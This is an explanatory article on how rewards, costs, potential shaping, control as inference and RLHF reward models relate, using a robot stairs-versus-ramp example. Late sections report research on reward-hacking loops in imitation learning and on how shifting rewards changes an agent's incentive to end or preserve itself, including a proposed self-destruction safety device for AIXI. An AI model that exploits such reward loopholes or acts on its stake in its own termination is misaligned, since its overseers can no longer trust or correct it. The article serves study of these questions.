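# Reward and cost equivalence under a known world model, and what it means for learning from human feedback

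## Rewards, costs and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Control engineering is the older discipline of designing controllers for physical systems such as aircraft, motors and chemical plants. Both fields study how to choose actions one after another so that a system behaves well, and both score each step with a number. Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat this number as a reward and maximize its total, while control engineers usually treat it as a cost and minimize its total. Negating a reward gives a cost, and vice versa, so the two problems have the same solutions when everything else is held fixed.

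A correct model of what each action leads to lets a designer replace a reward with one that looks quite different and still get the same best behaviour. Many of these substitutions stop working when the model is wrong or the environment changes. They also raise further questions when a program infers the reward from people's judgements, which is part of how companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

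### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, which contains everything relevant to what happens next. The agent (a program, robot or controller) takes an action a, and the dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. Each step has a reward r(s, a, s′), which may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Control engineers more often write the next state as a fixed function f(s, a) plus a random disturbance, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*.

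A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Following a policy produces a series of rewards, and the return is their sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about an eighth as much as an immediate one, while at γ = 1 there is no discount. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a problem that never ends.

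Since chance affects what happens, the sensible comparison between policies is by expected return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average from that state. Under an optimal policy, V(s) equals the highest Q available, so the best actions have advantage 0 and all others have negative advantage. The regret of a decision is the expected return lost by not choosing the best action, which equals −A(s, a) under an optimal policy.

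Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, uses these equations to find an optimal policy. In the version Vernade and colleagues describe, one computes Q for a starting policy, switches in each state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Each round requires knowing the dynamics, p.

### The stairs and the ramp

For example, a robot has to reach another floor and can take the stairs or a ramp. The task has a single step and no discount. The stairs cost 1 if the robot arrives safely and 11 if it falls, and the ramp always costs 3. In dry weather the robot falls on the stairs with probability 0.1, so their expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, and the robot should take them. In rain the probability of a fall rises to 0.5, which raises the expected cost of the stairs to 6 and makes the ramp the better route. In general, if the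 probability of a fall is p, the stairs have an expected cost of 1 + 10p, which is lower than the ramp's cost only when p is below 0.2.

Expressed as rewards, the dry-weather values of Q are −2 for the stairs and −3 for the ramp. The optimal policy takes the stairs, so the value of the starting state is −2, the stairs have an advantage of 0 and the ramp has an advantage of −1. Choosing the ramp gives a regret of 1. If the robot chose between the routes with equal probability, the value of the starting state would be −2.5, and the stairs would have an advantage of +0.5 relative to that policy.

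The costs 1, 11 and 3 apply to outcomes, while 2 and 3 apply to actions. The 2 was calculated using the dry-weather dynamics, so an engineer who stores only the action costs has an objective that gives the right answer in dry weather but the wrong one when it rains. An engineer who stores the outcome costs can recalculate the action costs with the new probability. Both objectives are correct in dry weather and lead the robot to make the same choice, so we can't tell from that choice which objective it has.

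### True dynamics and world models

The dynamics are a fact about the environment, whether or not anyone knows them. A world model is the agent's or designer's representation of the dynamics. It may be exact, as when the rules of a board game fix every next position, or it may be estimated from data. The robot's world model is a single number, the fall probability it uses in its calculation. If rain raises the true probability to 0.5 but the model stays at 0.1, the robot still calculates an expected cost of 2 for the stairs and climbs them, but the true average cost is 6.

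Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, separate two questions that writers often conflate, namely whether the algorithm has the model or the model is known only "to the gods", and whether the robot can jump between states. With a model, the algorithm can simulate these jumps. It computes what would happen if the robot took some action from a distant state, and solves the problem before the robot moves. Without a model, the robot has to go to that state and try the action.

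They also compared learning with and without an explicit model in grid mazes where each move always has the same result. The first method explored the maze, recorded where each action led, and then used that record to run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. The second was Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its estimates of Q after every step without building a map. On a representative maze, the first method was about 250 times faster than the quickest version of Q-learning that reliably found the right values for every state, and it took about 47 times fewer actions.

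That result depends heavily on certainty. In a maze without chance, trying an action once shows where it always leads. But a robot that climbs the dry stairs ten times has about a one in three chance of never falling, and if it never falls, a model built from those climbs alone would put the fall probability at zero. Georgiev and colleagues accept that exploring once and then planning does not carry over to environments with chance, where one can at best estimate the probabilities to some level of confidence.

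### Where the two vocabularies come from

In a control problem, an engineer typically writes the cost as a formula. The textbook case is the linear quadratic regulator, a controller for systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and action. For one state variable and one control, the cost is the sum over time of q·s² + ρ·a², where s is the distance from the target, a is the control effort, and q and ρ are weights that the designer picks. An engineer who also knows the linear dynamics can find the best controller by solving a matrix equation. Such costs are never negative, and a cost of zero means that the system sits at its target with no control effort. Controllers run physical plants, which also shaped the field's priorities. Vernade and colleagues observe that control engineers have historically put stability ahead of optimality.

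The word "reward" has a different origin. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to the study of animal behaviour, including Thorndike's law of effect and Skinner's operant conditioning, and date the combination of "reinforcement" with engineering methods to the 1960s. Steven LaValle, one of Georgiev's co-authors, writes in the *Terminology* section of his planning textbook that the field might have been called "cost-based learning" if its founders had chosen to minimise. In the usual picture, the agent receives its reward from the environment and needs to know neither how the reward is calculated nor how the environment responds to its actions. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers in this way, as a direct approach to control problems "with unknown transition probabilities".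 *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still defined the subject as optimal control when the dynamics are unknown.

Reinforcement learning and control engineering approach the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, differently. In reinforcement learning, it is a benchmark in which the reward grows with running speed and the program learns its own gait. According to Vernade and colleagues, a control engineer would break the robot into six joints, write an approximate equation of motion for each, and make every joint follow a prescribed angle.

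Glossaries in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) match the terms in much the same way:

| Reinforcement learning | Control |
|---|---|
| Agent, environment | Controller, system |
| Action | Control input |
| Policy | Feedback law |
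| Reward | Stage cost, with the sign reversed |
| Return | Accumulated cost, with the sign reversed |
| Value function | Cost-to-go, with the sign reversed |
| Planning | Solving the problem with a known model |
| Learning | Solving the problem without a model |

The last two rows concern the world model and have no connection with the sign. Rewards and costs can each be used with known or unknown dynamics, although the two fields usually pair costs with known dynamics and rewards with unknown dynamics. Engineers have worked on adaptive control, the control of systems with uncertain or changing dynamics, since the 1960s. In a demonstration by Vernade and colleagues, the friction in a system drops to a hundredth of its original level partway through, and an adaptive controller retunes itself and keeps tracking its target. Conversely, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points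 out that reinforcement learning with known dynamics and continuous states and actions is stochastic optimal control.

### Learning from human feedback

For some tasks, nobody can write down the cost and no environment supplies the reward. For example, there is no formula for how clear an explanation is or how kind a tone is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers a numerical reward from people's choices. Researchers first used it on simulated control tasks and later on language models. For a language model, RLHF works as follows.

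1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person says which answer is better. If the person ranks several answers, the ranking breaks up into pairs, so that a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a function r that assigns a score to any answer, so that its scores account for the comparisons.
4. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

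Fitting the scores requires some assumption about how they produce choices. The standard one is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers A to B the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The probability of choosing an option is one half when the two scores are equal and about 0.73 when its score is higher by 1. Suppose someone compares the robot's two routes, and each route's score is its expected return. In dry weather the stairs score −2 and the other route −3, so the person would choose the stairs about 73 times in 100. In rain the scores are −6 and −3, and the person would choose the stairs about 5 times in 100. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons don't fully determine the objective.

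Knox's slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* describe fitting as a search for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a single comparison, this means minimising log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The signs are easy to get wrong, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick print the expression with the two scores swapped. A reward model trained on their version would learn to favour the answers that people rejected.

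### Whether costs, rewards and preferences differ in kind

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's main claim is that this procedure wrongly treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. They write of "ontological differences" between the three, and Lambert repeats the claim in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his 2026 course on RLHF. In the lecture, he says that costs come from control theory and are physical, measurable and given, while rewards come from psychology and are a convenient signal to maximise. He describes preferences as human, relational and unstable, and says it is not obvious that a single number can represent them.

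Part of the argument is that people's preferences are unstable, whereas reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward function, so that the same action in the same state always earns the same amount. Preferences drift, even during a long labelling session, and depend on how an interface displays the options. Another part concerns whether a single number can represent preferences at all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of a single utility. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can compare any two options, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert holds that essentially none of the axioms hold for the people who label data. He concludes that RLHF uses the optimisers of reinforcement learning without the guarantees that mathematicians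 proved for a fixed reward. He adds in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the vocabulary hides the problem, since "value" can mean either an estimate of future reward or a moral principle.

The claim is weaker for costs and rewards than for preferences. In an earlier post on his blog Interconnects, Lambert grants that multiplying by minus one turns a cost into a reward. He also describes costs there as expressions that engineers select to elicit behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with calling them "given". The energy a motor uses is a physical quantity, but someone chooses the weights q and ρ, which set how much energy a centimetre of error is worth. Georgiev and colleagues prefer costs to rewards because they think people tend to invent rewards and adjust them until the robot does what they already had in mind. They propose optimising quantities such as time,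 energy or money, and allow that a reward could meet the same standard if it were as concrete as profit. Costs and rewards are therefore mathematically the same apart from their sign, and differ in where the number comes from and how freely people adjust it.

A human preference compares two options, whereas a reward or cost function scores each one. Even a person with perfectly steady tastes supplies only comparisons, and turning these into scores requires assuming a formula such as Bradley and Terry's. Once fitted, a reward model ranks answers like any other reward, and an optimiser can search for the answers it scores highest. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick therefore go too far when they say that most cost and reward functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour and that models of human preference cannot. But we lack a reason to think that people would like the answers the optimiser finds.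 In the studies that Lambert et al. cite, reward models agreed with human judgements between about 60 and 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Some of the shortfall from full agreement may come from people disagreeing with one another, which a better fit to the same data would not fix.

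## How a reward becomes a cost

### Changing the sign

Let the cost of every step be its reward with the sign reversed, so that c(s, a, s′) = −r(s, a, s′). Along any course of behaviour the total discounted cost is then

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … = −(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = −G

Cost is the negative of reward, and taking an expectation preserves the minus sign, so a policy with expected return J has expected total cost −J. The policies that maximise expected return are therefore exactly those that minimise expected total cost. If a policy's expected return is 0.5 below the maximum, its expected total cost is 0.5 above the minimum.

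The Bellman equations mirror each other in the same way. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and C*(s, a) the expected total cost of doing the same. Then

Q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

C*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γ min C*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum and minimum run over the next action a′. Multiplying the first equation by −1 turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the second, with C* = −Q*.

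The proof requires the dynamics p to be the same in both problems, but they can be any dynamics, known or unknown. Suppose one copy of a Q-learning program learns from rewards and another from costs. If both have the same experience and start from opposite estimates, their tables will differ only in sign after every update.

### What a known model adds

Value iteration is one way to solve the Bellman equation when the dynamics are known. It starts with any guess at the value of each state, computes the right-hand side of the equation from that guess, and uses the result as the next guess. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, gives the standard proof that this works. Each new estimate depends on the old ones only through γ times an average over next states, and the error in an average is no larger than the largest error in the values being averaged. Picking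 the best action doesn't increase the largest error either, so each round multiplies it by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce it to less than a tenth of its original size.

For comparison, Rawat ran several methods that work without a model on the problem of when to replace an engine. The problem has two states, with exact values of 5.34 and 4.31. After 50,000 steps of Q-learning, the larger of the two errors averaged about 0.02. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but value iteration is more accurate and doesn't require running the engine.

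The calculation can be infeasible even when the dynamics are known. The rules of Go are known, but the game has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to evaluate one by one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the rules to simulate 1,600 continuations before each move, and learned to estimate who was winning by playing against itself.

A known model also lets a designer rewrite the objective so that an action's later consequences count as soon as the agent acts. Designers do this with potential shaping, which they originally used to speed up learning.

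### Potential shaping

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of states with a goal worth 100 at the right-hand end. Every step costs 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can repeat the two steps forever and earn more than the goal is worth.

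Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such hints safely. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

r̃(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, the potential rises by 3 with each state to the right. A step to the right still earns the bonus, but a step to the left now loses 3, so a step right and a step back give a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

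Over a whole course of behaviour, the added terms cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the potentials cancel except the starting one, provided that the potential is zero wherever the task ends or that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so the extra term cannot change how policies rank.

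The Bellman equation gives the same result for every state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward r̃, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the shaped problem has Q̃*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their order and the gaps between them don't change. The same argument works for any fixed policy, so advantages don't change and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

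The version for costs differs only in using a minimum instead of a maximum. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove it and credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, which he called the transformation method.

As with the sign change, the proof holds for any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. A designer who knows the dynamics has more options, such as successor redistribution, which changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their expected value the same.

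Shaping can help a program learn faster because a good potential approximates the values the program is trying to learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a program that learns from shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that learns from the original rewards but starts with the potential as its estimate of Q. In one of the grid worlds that Ng and colleagues used, each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the true value. If they had misjudged the 0.8, the program would have started from a worse estimate, but the best policy would have stayed the same.

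### The advantage as a cost

The most informative potential is the optimal value function itself, V*. The expected shaped reward of an action is then

Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

which is its advantage under the optimal policy. Reversing the sign gives the regret, an expected cost that is never negative and is zero exactly when the action is best. Any reward function with a well-defined optimal value can be turned into a cost of this kind. In dry weather, taking the stairs has an expected cost of 2 − 2 = 0 and taking the ramp costs 3 − 2 = 1.

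Costs can also be delayed. Suppose the robot first chooses between two corridors, one leading to the stairs and the other to the ramp, and walking down either costs nothing. Under the original costs, the two choices differ only one step later. The optimal value in dry weather is −2 at the foot of the stairs, −3 at the foot of the ramp and −2 at the fork. With these values as potentials and no discount, the corridor to the stairs costs −[0 − 2 + 2] = 0, and the corridor to the ramp costs −[0 − 3 + 2] = 1. Climbing the ramp afterwards costs 0, since by then the robot has no alternative, so the whole cost of choosing the wrong corridor falls on the step where the robot chooses it.

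An agent with these costs can act optimally by picking the lowest-cost action in each state, without considering what follows. Knox points out that the discount factor also stops mattering. If the best action in every state has an advantage of zero, a policy avoids all expected cost only by never choosing a worse action, however much later steps count.

But finding V* requires solving the original problem. Knox adds that running reinforcement learning on the optimal advantage wastes computation, since the best action is the one with the highest advantage. In practice, designers use an approximation of V* as the potential and let the program learn the rest.

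Only the expected cost of an action is guaranteed not to be negative. When the robot climbs the dry stairs safely, the shaped cost is 1 − 2 = −1, and when it falls the cost is 11 − 2 = 9. These average to zero at the dry-weather probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The safe climb has a negative cost because it turned out better than the expected outcome under the optimal policy. In an environment without chance, each action has only one outcome, so no step can have a negative cost.

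Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised all the rewards that have the same optimal actions under given dynamics. A reward belongs to this family if some potential turns it into an expected cost that is zero for those actions and positive for all others. These positive costs can be any size. In dry weather, the optimal policy would take the stairs whether the ramp's shaped cost was 0.01 or 1,000, but a robot that sometimes makes mistakes would be penalised very differently for them. Potential shaping alone doesn't allow this variation, because it leaves the gaps between actions unchanged.

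### Cost as negative log-probability

A cost can also be read as a measure of how improbable success is. This approach is called control as inference, and the standard introduction is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). Levine attaches an imaginary yes-or-no event, called optimality, to each step and supposes that it occurs with probability exp(r), or exp(−c) in terms of cost. A step that costs 0 is certain to succeed in this sense, one that costs 1 succeeds with probability 0.37, and one that costs 3 with probability 0.05. Adding costs multiplies the probabilities, so if the total cost of a series of steps is 4, the probability that they all succeed is exp(−4), or about 0.018.

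The costs can't be negative here, because exp(−c) would then exceed 1. Levine notes that subtracting the largest possible reward from the reward at every step meets this condition, which is harmless in his setting because every course of behaviour has the same number of steps.

Choosing an action then becomes a question about evidence. Suppose that every step succeeded. Which actions did the agent probably take? If the dynamics involve no chance, the probability of each possible course of behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its return, so the best course is also the most probable. Suppose the stairs always cost exactly 2 and the ramp exactly 3, and that the robot was equally likely to try either. Given success, it took the stairs with probability

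e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.73

The Bradley–Terry model of a person comparing the two routes also gives 0.73, because both formulas are the logistic function of the difference in cost.

A robot that chose its route with these probabilities would take the ramp about a quarter of the time, so the method optimises something slightly different from expected return. Levine shows that it maximises expected return plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Dividing all the costs by a small number, called the temperature, gives entropy less weight. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot takes the stairs with a probability of more than 0.9999.

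Levine doesn't present the connection as new, and he names Todorov's 2008 work on the duality between control and estimation as one of its forerunners. The connection appeals to engineers because it lets them apply the many existing methods of approximate inference to control problems.

#### Optimism about luck

The method goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. To find the probability that a route succeeds, one averages exp(−c) over its outcomes, and minus the logarithm of that average takes the place of the expected cost. For the stairs in rain, this gives

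−log(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × e⁻¹¹) ≈ 1.69

The true expected cost of the stairs is 6. The ramp has only one outcome and keeps its cost of 3, so the stairs wrongly appear better. They would appear better until the probability of a fall reached about 0.86, but the ramp is actually better from 0.2 upwards.

Raising the cost of a fall would barely discourage dangerous actions. If a fall cost 1,000 instead of 11, the result would still be 1.69 to two decimal places, because e⁻¹¹ is already close to zero. However high the penalty, an even chance of disaster adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the cost of the good outcome.

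The optimism comes from treating success as evidence about the environment as well as about the robot's actions. A robot that climbs in rain and succeeds probably didn't fall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fall given success is about 1 in 22,000, while the true probability is 1 in 2. Levine describes this as assuming the agent can change the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from the true ones. The 1.69 is an expected cost of about 1.00 with falls almost eliminated, plus a penalty of about 0.69 for eliminating them.

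Bayes' rule is applied correctly here. If exp(−c) really were the chance of passing some test, and passing were all that mattered, the robot should take the stairs, which would pass 18 per cent of the time against the ramp's 5 per cent. But the costs of 1, 3 and 11 came from a problem in which the designer wanted to minimise the average cost, and taking exponentials before averaging changed the objective to maximising the average of exp(−c).

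Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics at their true values and infer only the actions. Formally, he looks for the distribution over courses of behaviour that comes closest to the one conditioned on success, while requiring the next states to follow p(s′ | s, a). The resulting equation averages over next states in the ordinary way:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The stairs in rain then have a cost of 6 again. At a temperature of 1, the robot would choose them about 5 per cent of the time, down from 79 per cent before the correction. An algorithm can compute the average from a known model or estimate it from experience, since the next states it encounters follow the true dynamics.

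Rawat calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference and gives the uncorrected formula with a temperature τ. Under this formula, lowering the temperature, which brings the choice of action closer to optimal when outcomes are not random, makes the optimism worse. At τ = 0.1 the stairs in rain cost 1.07, almost as if a fall were impossible, while at τ = 10 they cost about 4.8 and the method chooses the ramp. Changing the units of cost can therefore change the route the uncorrected method chooses.

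The same mistake can arise in systems without optimality variables. The Decision Transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021, learns from recorded behaviour to predict the action that went with a given future return. To get good behaviour, users ask it for the action that goes with a high return. Rawat reports that Paster and colleagues showed in 2022 that in a simple gambling problem it chose risky gambles over the better safe action, and that unlimited data would not correct this. The robot would make the same mistake, because the lowest cost in its records is 1 and only the stairs ever produce it. Asking for a cost of 1 therefore returns the stairs even in rain.

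*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects to the optimality variables themselves. It attributes their popularity to mathematical convenience and proposes using the probability that an action really is optimal, given the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Under that definition, an agent that knows the costs and the dynamics has nothing to infer, because each action either is optimal or isn't. The objection seems right about the meaning of exp(−c), which is a score that behaves like a probability. But it doesn't undermine the corrected equation, which also follows directly from maximising expected return plus entropy.

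### Which changes are safe

Multiplying every reward or cost by the same positive number scales all expected totals by that factor, so their order doesn't change under any dynamics. Potential shaping also preserves this order. Skalse and colleagues show that, apart from changes to rewards an agent can never receive, these are essentially the only changes that preserve its preferences between all gambles over courses of behaviour. Their result requires the potential to be the same in every starting state. Adding a constant to the reward or cost at every step, however, can change the best policy when a task can end.

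A nonlinear change can reverse a decision even if it keeps all the outcomes in the same order. The table gives each route's average cost after several changes to the robot's costs, along with the result of the uncorrected inference.

| Change | Stairs, dry | Stairs, rain | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Multiply by 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Shape with the dry-weather value | 0 | 4 | 1 |
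| Square | 13 | 61 | 9 |
| Minus the log of the average exp(−cost) | 1.11 | 1.69 | 3 |

The correct route is the stairs in dry weather and the ramp in rain. Multiplying and shaping preserve both choices. Squaring makes the robot too cautious, because a fall now has a cost of 121 and the robot takes the ramp even when the stairs are dry. Taking exponentials makes it too willing to take risks. Neither change alters the ranking of the three outcomes, with a safe climb best and a fall worst. That ranking is enough to choose a route when the outcome of each is certain, but weighing a one-in-ten chance of a fall against a certain trip up the ramp also requires knowing how much worse the fall is.

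Over several steps, a nonlinear change to the costs can reverse which option has the lower total, even when nothing is random. Two steps that cost 2 each total 4, which is more than a single step that costs 3. If each step's cost is squared, the two steps total 8 and the single step costs 9, so the two steps now have the lower total.

Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, study a case in which engineers might want to turn a reward into a cost. Let x be the distance from a target, and let γ be the factor by which each later step is discounted. One objective takes the discounted sum of x²/2 over time, then the exponential of minus that sum. The other takes the exponential of −x²/2 at each step, then the discounted sum of the results. Both are higher when the system stays near the target, and an inequality links them, but in general they lead to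 different controllers. If the system starts far away, reaches the target after T steps and stays there, the first objective is close to zero whatever T is, because the large early distances dominate the sum. The second is roughly γᵀ/(1 − γ), which is larger when the system arrives sooner.

They tried both on a simulated double pendulum, two linked rods that a controller has to swing up and balance, with fully known dynamics and no randomness. The step-by-step exponential, combined with a newer optimisation method called SOAP, produced a controller that held the rods upright consistently. With the quadratic cost, the same method produced one that held them upright only briefly. They also prove that the best controller for the new objective does strictly better than any linear quadratic regulator, but only as measured by the new objective. The regulator remains optimal on the quadratic cost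 it is designed for. The pendulum result is better evidence for the change, because holding the rods upright was the aim under either objective.

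## Why the zero point matters when a task can end

Suppose a designer adds the same constant k to the reward at every step. If the task never ends, every policy receives an extra

k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 10 to every policy's expected return under any dynamics, so the best policy stays the best by the same margin.

If the task ends after T steps, the agent collects the constant k only T times, which adds k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return. So the constant matters whenever the agent's choices affect when the task ends. Suppose an agent can either finish in three steps or loop forever, the constant is its only reward, and γ = 0.9. At +1 a step, the return is 10 for looping and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for finishing, so the agent loops. At −1 a step, the returns are −10 and −2.71, so it finishes.

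A reward for finishing makes the agent prefer to finish only if it is large enough. If the agent earns +1 per step and γ = 0.9, it loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 in later rewards by finishing, so the reward for finishing has to exceed 9. At γ = 0.99, it has to exceed 99.

The constant can also change the choice between two routes that both end. Suppose the ramp takes the robot three steps that cost 1 each, the stairs take one step, and there is no discount. In dry weather the stairs cost 2 on average and the ramp costs 3. Subtracting 1 from the cost of every step lowers the stairs to 1 and the ramp to 0, so the robot switches from the stairs to the ramp. In rain the stairs cost 6 on average and the ramp still costs 3. Adding 2 to the cost of every step raises the stairs to 8 and the ramp to 9, so the robot switches from the ramp to the stairs.

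Designers can accidentally introduce a constant when they turn rewards into costs. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting c = 1 − r gives non-negative costs, which control as inference requires. But minimising the total of 1 − r means maximising the total of r − 1, so the designer has subtracted 1 from the reward at every step.

### Giving the end of the task a reward

Textbooks usually represent the end of a task as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every step has a reward of 0. A designer who adds a constant to the other rewards normally leaves these zeros unchanged, which can change which behavior is best. Giving the absorbing state an explicit reward and shifting it too fixes this. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that finishes in three steps at +1 a step then receives 2.71 before the end and 7.29 after it, for a total of 10, the same as an agent that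 loops forever.

The table adds a reward of 5 for finishing, which is worth 4.05 after the discount.

| Constant per step | Loop forever | Finish, absorbing state at 0 | Finish, absorbing state shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| +1 | 10 | 6.76 | 14.05 |
| −1 | −10 | 1.34 | −5.95 |

Adding 1 to every step makes looping better than finishing if the absorbing state's reward stays at 0. If that reward shifts by the same amount, finishing is better by 4.05 in every row. Potential shaping avoids the problem because the potential has to be zero where the task ends. A potential that is constant everywhere else and adds 1 to each ordinary step therefore also adds the missing 9 to the last step.

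Without a discount, the rewards after the end would add up to infinity. A designer can avoid this without discounting by setting a maximum number of steps and, if the task ends early, counting the remaining steps in the total.

### An idealised agent and its own termination

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the same effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it to prove results about very capable agents. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing more and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward treats death exactly like an absorbing state with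 a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that zero.

A version of the agent that knows its environment exactly never takes an action that means certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when one is available. Moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

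Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. They accept that such an agent would also pose a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The device also depends on the reward after death staying at 0. If designers shifted that reward along with the others, the agent would lose its incentive to destroy itself.

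An agent that has to learn about its environment can also underestimate its risk of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this risk, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero even when the true risk does not. The agent only observes its own survival, so everything it experiences is evidence for models in which it is safe. It may still expect to die from something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

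### Survival bias in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the learner earns more reward when D is higher. Researchers have used several formulas for this reward, including −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so they rank individual steps the same way.

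Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the formulas can nonetheless lead to different behaviour. In their smallest example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a discriminator trained on these two routes gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and nothing for going back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the learner gets more reward by repeating part of the demonstration than by copying the whole route.

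In other tasks the same bias helps. The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose task ends if it falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no influence. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task may therefore be weak evidence that the program learned anything from the expert.

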